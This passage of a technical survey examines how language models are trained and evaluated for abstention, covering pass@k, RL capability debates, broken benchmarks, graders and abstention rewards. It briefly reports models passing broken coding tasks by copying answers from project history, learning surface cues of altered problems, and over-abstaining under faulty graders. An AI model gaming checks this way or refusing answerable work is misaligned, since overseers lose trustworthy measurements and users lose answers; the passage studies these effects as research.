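Part of that gap would appear even if wording made no difference. A model with a 5% success rate on every version has only a 56% chance of solving a given version within 16 samples, so it would often solve one paraphrase and fail another by luck. Pooling attempts across versions still gives better evidence of inability than the same number of attempts at one prompt, because it makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation for the failures. But a model that succeeds on a Spanish translation may still answer incorrectly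 when someone asks in English.

Access to tools can matter more than the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of samples and the number of searches a model may make in each. In the paper's example, a model asked for the nationality of a film's director must first look up the director and then that person's nationality. If it may search only once and doesn't remember the missing fact, more attempts are just more guesses. Similarly, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting models run programs raised pass@k on AIME mathematics problems.

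### Problems that stay unsolved until training

Although p depends so much on the setup, researchers could at least fix the setup and sample until the results settle. Deng and colleagues report that once the number of samples is large enough, further sampling rarely solves any new problems. They call the remaining problems "k-rollout unsolvable" and use them as a practical measure of a model's limits. Their main comparison used k = 640 on a test set of 60 AIME problems.

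A stable set of unsolved problems is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Suppose the model had a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving each of ten problems on any given attempt. Going from 320 samples per problem to 640 would solve only about one more of them on average. The set would seem stable, even though the model could solve all ten with enough samples.

The set of problems a model can solve also changes with training. Deng and colleagues compared a base model, a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, and that fine-tuned version after reinforcement learning. Each step made some previously unsolved problems solvable and some previously solved ones unsolvable.

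GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no training signal (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) lists three current remedies: drawing more samples, rewarding a substitute for correctness such as the model's confidence, and adding hints. Drawing more samples takes more computation, and rewarding confidence may push the model towards a wrong answer.

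Hints work by splitting a rare success into more likely parts. If a solution needs two steps and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts, it completes both about once in 10,000. If a hint supplies the first step, the model finishes about once in 100. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this to problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solved. They trained it first with half of the written solution in the prompt, then with a quarter, and tested it with no hint. The number of problems with no success in 32 attempts fell from five to two on AIME 2024 and from six to three on AIME 2025.

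The six newly solved problems show that 32 failures don't rule out later success. The model may already have had some chance of solving them before training, since its success rate on each could have been as high as 9%. The benefit of training with hints may also shrink when the hints are removed. Le and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models with the *QuestA* method and tested them on their own training problems. Removing the hints lowered pass@8 by 27% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger.

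Training can also use the failures themselves. Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems where all eight samples had failed. They gave each wrong sample a reward of −1, without comparing it to the group average, so training made those answers less likely and shifted probability towards others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Some of the improvement may have come from problems the model could already solve occasionally, which are common among those with eight failures.

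The success rate before training is also a poor guide to what training can achieve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. Both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Comparing best runs exaggerates the effect of luck, but a gap this large suggests that the two versions differed in a way their accuracy did not show. If ignorance were labelled by failures before training, both versions would have received the same label.

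### The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability

These cases bear on a dispute that Yue and colleagues began in 2025. Many researchers believed that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards taught models new ways to reason. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with their trained versions at large values of k. If training had added ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model, however many attempts both had.

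Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of GRPO training, tested on competition mathematics that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
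| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but less likely to produce the rarer ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

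Chen and colleagues reply that a falling total can hide gains. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight samples, its pass@256 is already close to 100%, so further training on that problem can hardly raise it. But training can still make the model's answers less varied and reduce its chances on other problems. To look for hidden gains, they followed 265 problems on which the base model had failed 256 times.

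Early in training, the model solved 70 of these problems at least once in a new set of 256 samples. Chance could explain many of them. If a problem's success rate had not changed, a single success among all 512 samples would be as likely to fall in the second set as in the first. Five successes would all fall in the second set only 3% of the time, and just three problems had that many. By the end of training, the model had solved 38 problems it had not solved before training and failed on 152 it had, 32 of which had produced at least five correct samples before training. These results therefore support Yue and colleagues' finding of a decline more strongly than they support new ability.

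Tasks that need several searches may be different. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7B model on 200 questions with a search tool, then allowed up to five searches in each of 64 attempts. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the model solved five questions after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed one that it had. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The comparison with fine-tuning on written examples for the same 200 questions provides stronger evidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine test questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

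*Beyond Compression* also reports higher ceilings on hard problems. With 224 pooled attempts, the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 47% of AIME problems and the released version solved 90%. But the released version learned from larger models rather than from rewards, so this supports Yue and colleagues' view that fine-tuning on stronger models' outputs can raise the ceiling. The only model in the comparison trained with reinforcement learning, a DeepSeek model, did no better with many attempts than a version fine-tuned on written solutions.

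Research on models' internals hasn't settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end, and interprets them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both conclusions could be true, since the two papers measure different things.

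By late 2026, both simple answers had become hard to defend. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limits of reinforcement learning depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a long training run that kept expanding the set of problems the model could solve on some difficult tasks but stopped making progress on others.

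Sampling may not be able to settle part of the dispute. When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 256 times, training may have created an ability or raised an existing success rate of, say, 1 in 10,000. The difference matters for theories of learning, but much less for abstention. If training raises p to 0.6, the model should change from abstaining to answering (with λ = 1), whether p started at zero or at 1 in 10,000.

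### Lucky hits

Sampling can also make a model look more capable than it is. With eight blind guesses on a four-option question, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 blind guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that pass@k at large k is vulnerable to this, because one correct answer is enough and mathematics benchmarks usually don't check the reasoning.

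Lucky guesses are less of a concern with programming problems, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues took the school-level problems in GSM8K that a model solved in under 5% of samples, and checked by hand the reasoning in every response with a correct answer. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning.

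The AIME 2024 check excluded 12 of the 30 problems because they looked easy to guess. A model answering without reasoning got them right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. Of the remaining 18, the base model solved seven in under 5% of samples. Five of those seven had at least one sound solution, one had none and one was unclear. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's rare successes, though this check covers very few problems.

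*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are correct. Reading every solution is too slow for large tests, so a second language model judges the reasoning. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with c replaced by the number of samples that meet both conditions. If four of 64 samples have the right answer but only one of those four has correct reasoning, pass@16 is 69% and CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

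This works only if the judge detects bad reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested that by altering 720 correct solutions in four ways and giving them to three judge models, including R1-distill, the judge from the original proposal. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted.

| Change to the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
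| One number in the reasoning changed | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Two of the judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but accepted more of them when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning. These judges seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Some of the altered numbers may have been harmless slips in side calculations, but that wouldn't explain why the judges accepted more solutions when the error was repeated.

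The correction also has little effect on newer models. Across four benchmarks, the average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The smaller gap could mean that newer models guess less, but it isn't conclusive because the judges miss errors in the reasoning. So CoT-Pass@k can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, at least with judges like these.

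Checking the reasoning doesn't help with most factual questions, where the response may be just a name. A simpler safeguard is to use the share of samples that are correct, rather than whether any are. On a four-option question, for example, blind guessing would get two out of eight right on average, so labeling the question as known based on that result would reward the model for guessing.

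## When the question or the grader is at fault

A model can fail every attempt at a question without lacking any knowledge or skill, because the question may have no correct answer or the scoring may reject correct ones. As the earlier Bayes' rule example showed, we can't distinguish a broken question from one the model can't answer by collecting more failures. Someone has to inspect the question, the reference answer and the grader.

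### Five faults that look like ignorance

| Fault | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Which album did Oasis record with John Lennon? | None. Lennon died in 1980, before the band formed. |
| Missing information | Someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17. Which number is missing? | The answer depends on where the run starts. |
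| No solution | Find a whole number whose square ends in 7. | There isn't one. Squares end in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9. |
| Wrong reference answer | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? The dataset's answer is Happy Mondays. | Oasis |
| Grader that rejects right answers | What angle do a clock's hands form at 2:15? The grader accepts only the text "22.5°", and the model writes "45/2 degrees". | 22.5 degrees, in any clear notation |

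The blackboard problem comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025). In the original version, the numbers start at 1 and the answer is 7, because removing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69 gives the right average. If the problem doesn't specify the starting number, removing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 fits equally well. A model trained only to solve problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

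A bare "I don't know" is not the best response to any of the five questions. When the premise is false or no solution exists, the model should say so, and that claim can be right or wrong. When information is missing, the model should say what is missing. When only the scoring is at fault, it should answer the question. If a designer labeled all five questions as unknown to the model because it had failed them many times, the reward would favor "I don't know" over these more informative responses, even on the Boardwalk and clock questions, where the model knows the answer.

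Other lists of faults include cases of ordinary ignorance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests models on a collection of questions with six reasons for abstaining: missing context, a false premise, an ambiguous request, a matter of opinion, an answer that nobody knows yet, and an answer that has changed since the model's training. A question in the last group has a correct answer today, but a model trained on older data lacks it.

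### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Programming offers some of the best evidence on how often the scoring is at fault, because OpenAI had engineers inspect tasks that its models kept failing. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 based on problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem report and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. Three experts had already reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks from which the set was chosen.

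OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected working solutions. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. For example, one task description covers a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests also check two other repairs the original programmer made at the same time. A further 5.1%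 had miscellaneous faults.

The 138 tasks that o3 "did not consistently solve" could include one it solved in 40 of its 64 runs, so 59.4% is not the chance that a task with 64 straight failures is broken. That chance may well be higher, since a test that requires an unstated name will reject nearly every attempt, but OpenAI gives no separate figure. The 59.4% also does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4% of the full 500.

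A success doesn't prove that a task is sound, either, because the model may have already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later in 2026 audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project files, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, starting from the description,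 tests and reference solution.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers agreed with 74% of the fault categories that the agents had assigned, and they more often saw several faults in one task. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. So even experts who can see the reference solution don't produce a single agreed list of broken tasks. Both counts also omit any faults that the filter missed in the other 445 tasks.

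Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail every time.

Yet models pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Tests that check too little were the main fault in about 30 tasks, so they probably explain only some of these passes. In others, models may have guessed a hidden requirement or copied the solution. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models found the answer in a project's saved history. For an ignorance label, a test that checks too little causes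 the opposite error to one that is too narrow, since it marks a task as within the model's ability when the model's solution is incomplete.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the usual reason is a broken task rather than an incapable model. It advises test designers to write a reference solution that passes every grader, which proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one right answer. The graders may still reject other right answers. In a simulated flight booking, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

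The rule is meant for testing strong models and would mislead anyone training a small one. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters fails a competition problem 100 times, the problem is probably just too hard for it. A stronger model has a lower prior probability of inability, but the probability that the question is broken stays the same. As models improve, broken questions will therefore make up a growing share of the questions with no successful samples, and ignorance labels based on failures will become less accurate.

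### How a rejected answer becomes a lesson in abstention

Faulty scoring distorts benchmark results, and in training it can also change the model's behavior. Wei and colleagues showed this by replacing their grader, a large language model, with a program that compared the answer's text to the reference. With each grader, they trained Llama-3.1-8B using retrieved documents and the plain ternary reward. They also report a truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

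| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Trained with a language model as grader | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Trained with text comparison | about 0% | 3.6% | about 96% | −3.6 |

The last row follows from the reported scores. If 3.6% of answers are wrong and truthfulness is −3.6, almost none are correct. The model had answered nearly half the questions correctly before training, so the drop cannot reflect what it knew. Wei and colleagues explain that its answers rarely matched the reference word for word, so the program counted many correct ones as wrong.

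The arithmetic of the ternary reward shows why this leads to abstention. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer, and suppose it rejects all wrong ones. A model with success rate p then earns +1 with probability ap and −λ otherwise, so answering beats abstaining only when

p > λ / ((1 + λ)a).

With λ = 1 and a perfect grader, the threshold is 0.5. If the grader accepts only 60% of correct answers, the threshold rises to 0.83. If it accepts fewer than half, the threshold is above 1, and the reward favors abstaining even for a model that is always right.

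In a group of eight samples with six correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, an accurate grader gives the abstention an advantage of −0.90 and each correct answer +0.54, so training encourages the correct answers. A grader that rejects all seven answers gives the abstention +2.65 and each answer −0.38, whether it is correct or not. This encourages the model to abstain, because the penalty meant to discourage guessing also applies to correct answers that the grader rejects. With a binary reward of 1 and 0, the same grader would have no effect here, because a rejected answer and an abstention both earn 0.

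A reward based on ignorance labels can preserve a grading mistake. If text comparison rejects all 256 samples for a question, including any correct ones, the question is labeled as unknown to the model. A better grader during training would not help, because the label overrides the grader.

Wrong examples may also encourage refusal on other questions. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to decide whether evidence supports a causal claim. Training began with written examples, and for one version Yin shuffled the answers among the questions. That version rejected 91.1% of 281 sound claims, compared with 1.1% for the version trained on correct pairs and 8.9% for the original model. These figures come from an automatic judge that proved unreliable elsewhere in the study. Random labels don't always cause widespread refusal.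 The model that Jha and colleagues taught to abstain on a random 30% of questions still attempted most problems after reinforcement learning.

Grading with a language model removes many false rejections, but it can't correct a wrong reference answer. When Wei and colleagues had three language models judge the results, the truthfulness score stayed between 35.6 and 39.7. All three compared responses with the same reference answers, so an error in those answers would have affected all three scores.

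### Questions made unanswerable on purpose

Researchers can write questions that have no answer, so they know the correct label in advance instead of inferring it from failures. This works only if the questions really are unanswerable.

Models need some training of this kind, because ordinary reinforcement learning makes them less likely to notice that a question has no answer. Shi and colleagues call this the "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training on mathematics and on 8% afterwards. Later models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models' abstention lagged further behind their ability to answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models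 under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Models sometimes recognized in their reasoning that information was missing but gave a definite answer anyway, and they still sometimes did this after plain GRPO training.

Shi and colleagues built a training set by having o3-mini, an OpenAI model, alter competition problems in one of five ways: deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an intact problem or "I don't know" on an altered one, and 0 otherwise. Replacing 10% of the training problems with altered ones had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

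| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstains on altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on GSM8K school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on AMC 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The result varied by model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture abstained on only 1% of the altered competition problems. It started abstaining reliably when altered problems made up 30% of the mixture.

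The labels were less certain than the method suggests. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct, so about one label in eight was wrong. For GPT-4o the figure was 66.78%, and the alterations that failed often left the problem solvable. Even after discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a final kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. One doubtful label is in a published example, where a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15 and the question is "What is the previous angle?" The researchers count this as unanswerable, but a reader could take "previous" to mean the angle just mentioned and answer 22.5 degrees.

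The scoring can also reject a good response. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" earned the reward on an altered problem, so a model that proved the problem had no solution and wrote "no solution" would have earned 0, the same as one that invented a number.

This reward also affects intact problems. Let u be the probability, judging by its wording, that a problem is an altered one, and let p be the model's success rate if it is intact. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better when

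p < u / (1 − u).

If a model couldn't tell altered problems from intact ones and 10% were altered, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than answering on any problem with a success rate below 0.11. If half were altered, abstaining would have a higher expected reward on every problem the model didn't always solve. Models can usually tell something from the wording, but this incentive may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on solvable tests fell from 36% with no altered problems in the training set to 25% when half were altered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy held fairly steady.

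*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for identifying what is missing from an unanswerable question as well as for abstaining. One example problem states that cos(arctan x) = x for a positive x and asks for x² + y. A useful response says that y is undefined, whereas a bare "I don't know" might only mean that the model couldn't find x. On unanswerable questions, the reward is 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a small language model judges that the response correctly identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1.

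They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on written examples and then trained it with this reward. On their own test set, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Abstention on answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, that figure reached 36.2%, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

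The reward teaches a model to detect faulty questions, but that penalty makes it unsuitable for teaching the model to admit ignorance. If a problem is clearly solvable but too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model should guess. Even on a problem it could never solve, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than guessing only if the chance that the problem was unanswerable exceeded 50% when the model gave a perfect explanation, or 77% when it gave none.

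### Marks of construction

A model can earn the reward on altered problems by recognizing the alteration, without working out whether the problem has an answer. Shi and colleagues cite a clock problem changed to "25:15 o'clock", which any model could learn to spot. To avoid such obvious alterations, they let o3-mini choose the type of alteration for each problem, or decline to alter it. They also added the instruction about saying "I don't know" to every problem. If only the altered problems had included it, the model could have learned to abstain whenever the instruction appeared.

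Other signs that a problem was altered are harder to remove. One model wrote all the alterations, so they may be phrased similarly. The originals are well-known competition problems, and a model that has memorized them could detect a missing clause by comparing the problem with the original. It might then abstain correctly on these problems but miss the same kind of gap in a user's question.

Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues, because the models also abstained on unanswerable questions written by people. The result on word problems supports this. The 99% on factual questions is weaker evidence, because every question in that test was unanswerable and the answerable questions in other tests were all mathematical. A model that had learned to abstain on any factual question would have scored just as well.

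*Abstain-R1* allows a better comparison because it reports abstention rates on both answerable and unanswerable questions for two test sets. The difference between the two rates shows how well a model separates the two kinds of question. After training, this difference rose by 57 percentage points on the paper's own test set, which was built from the same sources as the training data. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in training, it rose by about 9 points, from 14.7 to 23.3. The different format may explain part of the smaller gain, but a model that had partly learned features specific to its training data would show the same pattern.

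Requiring an explanation makes this kind of gaming harder, since spotting an odd phrase doesn't reveal what is missing. Liang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the initial fine-tuning. That model did almost as well as the full version on abstention alone, abstaining on 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but it gave the right reason on only 8.5%. It had learned to recognize most cases where abstaining earned a reward but showed little sign of understanding why, though it may also have lacked practice in writing explanations.

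Matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions also help. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unanswerable language puzzles by deleting a single example from a solvable one, so the two versions differ in nothing else. Another safeguard would be to have the same model rewrite some problems in the same style but keep all the necessary information. If the trained model abstained on those as well, it would be responding to the rewriting.

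A model doesn't always learn to depend on a cue in its training data. Yin trained one version on prompts that revealed the criterion for judging each claim, and it still refused correctly in 95% to 97.5% of cases when the test prompts omitted it. The test used only eight question templates, from the same families as the training prompts, so the evidence is limited.

### Unsolved and unsolvable problems

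A model asked to prove a false statement will fail on every sample because no proof exists, but it can fail just as often on a true statement if the proof is hard enough. Two conjectures settled on the same day in November 2026 illustrate this.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerned polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and polyhedra. The conjecture was that the shortest route along the edges between any two corners of a polytope is never longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat faces. Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that researchers in the field disagreed about whether it was true.

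On November 24, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, showing that there are polytopes whose longest routes outgrow every polynomial. The company also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a statement about patterns in large collections of sets. Until then, every attempt to prove either conjecture had failed. No number of failed samples could have shown that proving the first was impossible and proving the second was only too hard.

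A long history of failure by experts is no better as evidence that a question is unanswerable. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted every attempt until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-readable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs. Any dataset that uses open problems as examples of unanswerable questions therefore has labels that can become wrong, as "nobody knows" did for the Riemann hypothesis that November.

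Only a proof or a construction can certify that a task is impossible, and it may be short even when finding it takes decades. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that a 216-character counterexample, found with Anthropic's Fable 5, refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain polynomial maps are reversible. Any model asked to prove that conjecture would have failed every time.

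Training problems can have certificates too. Checking the last digits of the squares of 0 to 9 proves that no square ends in 7. For the blackboard problem, the two sets of numbers that fit, one without 7 and the other without 37, prove that the question has no single answer. A dataset builder could require such a pair for every problem with a deleted fact and have a program check both sets, instead of relying on the judgment of the model that altered the problem. This works less well for factual questions, because showing that a premise is false requires evidence about the world.

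Even a certified label describes the task rather than what the model knows. A model whose training data ends before November 2026 might decline to prove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and call it an open problem. It would be right to decline, because no proof exists, but it would not know that the conjecture is false.

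## Rewarding abstention when no sampled answer is correct

A proof can show that a problem has no solution, but nothing comparable can show that a model doesn't know the answer to a question such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The main evidence is the model's own attempts to answer. Several training methods therefore treat a question as unknown to the model if every sampled answer is wrong, and reward the model for saying "I don't know".

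### Labels made before training and during it

Wei and colleagues made their labels from 256 samples per question before training and kept them fixed. They also used the labels to build supervised fine-tuning examples that paired each unknown question with either a plain "I don't know" or the model's own reasoning ending in that answer.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the label during training instead. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, here eight, so the label needs no extra sampling. The rewards depend on whether any of the eight is correct.

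| Group of eight samples | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | (does not occur) | +1 | −1 |

The label applies only to that training step, so it reflects what the model can do at that point.

Suppose the group for the Boardwalk question contains one "Oasis", five wrong band names and two abstentions. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other sample gets −0.38, so training discourages the abstentions as strongly as the wrong names. If the model had produced "The Stone Roses" instead of "Oasis", each abstention would get +1.73 and each wrong name −0.58. A single sample can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages abstention.

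The two methods score abstention differently on questions labeled as known. In the main version of Wei and colleagues' labeled reward, abstaining on such a question earns 0, so Chow's threshold of 0.5 still applies. Under KARL's rule, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to reasoning problems, with 16 samples per question. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short judgment of whether the draft is reliable, then gives an answer or says "I don't know". One reward checks the judgment against the draft. Another uses the question's label, giving +1 for a correct answer to a known question, −1 for abstaining on one, +1 for abstaining on an unknown question, and 0 for a wrong answer whatever the label. A wrong answer to a known question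 therefore scores higher on this reward than an abstention.

Huang and colleagues caution that their label marks "an empirical, policy-relative boundary rather than an oracle label". In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model's current way of responding. The label therefore depends on the model's state when sampled, the number of samples and the sampling settings. It doesn't show whether the model's parameters contain the answer.

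Even so, the label can be useful. When trained without the label-based reward, Qwen2.5-7B never abstained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and got 85.2% of them right. When trained with the reward, it abstained on 6.2% and still got 85.0% right, so nearly all the abstentions replaced wrong answers. On the harder MATH problems, the model trained with the reward abstained on 17.3%, and the share of correct answers fell only from 51.2% to 50.9%.

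### KARL's two training stages

Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining scores above average in every such group. The model therefore abstains more and more before it has learned to give the answers it is capable of giving, which Gao and colleagues call an "abstention trap". Once every sample is an abstention, training has no further effect.

KARL tries to avoid this by training in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the binary reward. Under that reward, groups without a correct answer have no effect on the model, so they can't push it towards abstaining. The other half use KARL's rule, which keeps some abstentions among the samples. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's rule, so that the model learns to abstain where it still fails.

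Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. On the test questions, wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. The table shows how correct answers and abstentions changed, and the effect of altering one part of the method at a time.

| Training | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward throughout | 56.3% | 0% |
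| KARL with standard settings | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% |
| KARL, second stage only | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL, binary reward for all of the first stage | 55.5% | 0% |
| KARL with 4 samples per question | 32.2% | 56.8% |
| KARL with 16 samples per question | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| KARL trained on hard questions | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| KARL trained on easy questions | 48.5% | 0.5% |

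The stated aim of the second stage is to turn wrong answers into abstentions without losing correct ones, but the results show only partial success. Compared with using the first stage throughout, the standard method raised abstention by 22.6 percentage points but lowered correct answers by 7.9 points, so abstentions replaced some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The model trained on a binary reward answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, 13.6 points more than the standard KARL model. Both started from the same model, so KARL's model abstained on, or got wrong, many questions that the starting model could have learned to answer. Its abstentions are therefore not a list of facts that the model lacks. The lower accuracy may still be worthwhile. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, KARL's model scores 26.0 per 100 questions and the binary-reward model scores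 12.6.

The mixture in the first stage also affects how often the model abstains. When every question in that stage used the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. The second stage offered +1 for abstaining on unknown questions, but the samples no longer contained any abstentions to reward. Granite had the same exploration problem on hard mathematics. Across these variants, the same starting model finished training with abstention rates between 0% and 57% on the test questions, so the final rate reflects the training schedule as well as the model's knowledge.

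### Finding an answer once and finding it reliably

KARL's rule is in effect a test of pass@8, but a user usually gets one attempt. Suppose the model always attempts an answer and is right 20% of the time. The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.8^8 = 0.83
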